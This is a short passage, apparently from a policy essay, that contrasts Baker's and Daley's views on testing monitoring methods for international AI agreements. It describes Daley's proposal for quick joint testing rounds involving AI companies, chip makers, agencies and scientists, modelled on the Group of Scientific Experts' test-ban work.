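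Baker and Daley both want people to build and test monitoring methods before governments negotiate seriously. They differ mainly on whether better privacy technology would calm the fear of espionage or better analysis would keep reviving it. Baker's view seems more plausible for a company and a regulator in one country, because a legislature or a court can decide how much evidence is enough and make the company accept the decision. Nobody has that authority over both Washington and Beijing, so the cycle Daley describes is a serious danger between them.

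Daley's main suggestion for slowing the loop is joint testing. He points to the work of the Group of Scientific Experts. Before governments had agreed on the test-ban treaty, the group developed and tested ideas that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. That work took two decades. Daley wants AI companies, chip makers, government agencies and independent scientists to run much shorter rounds of tests on what each method detects and what it leaks, starting with unofficial or separate national exercises if necessary.
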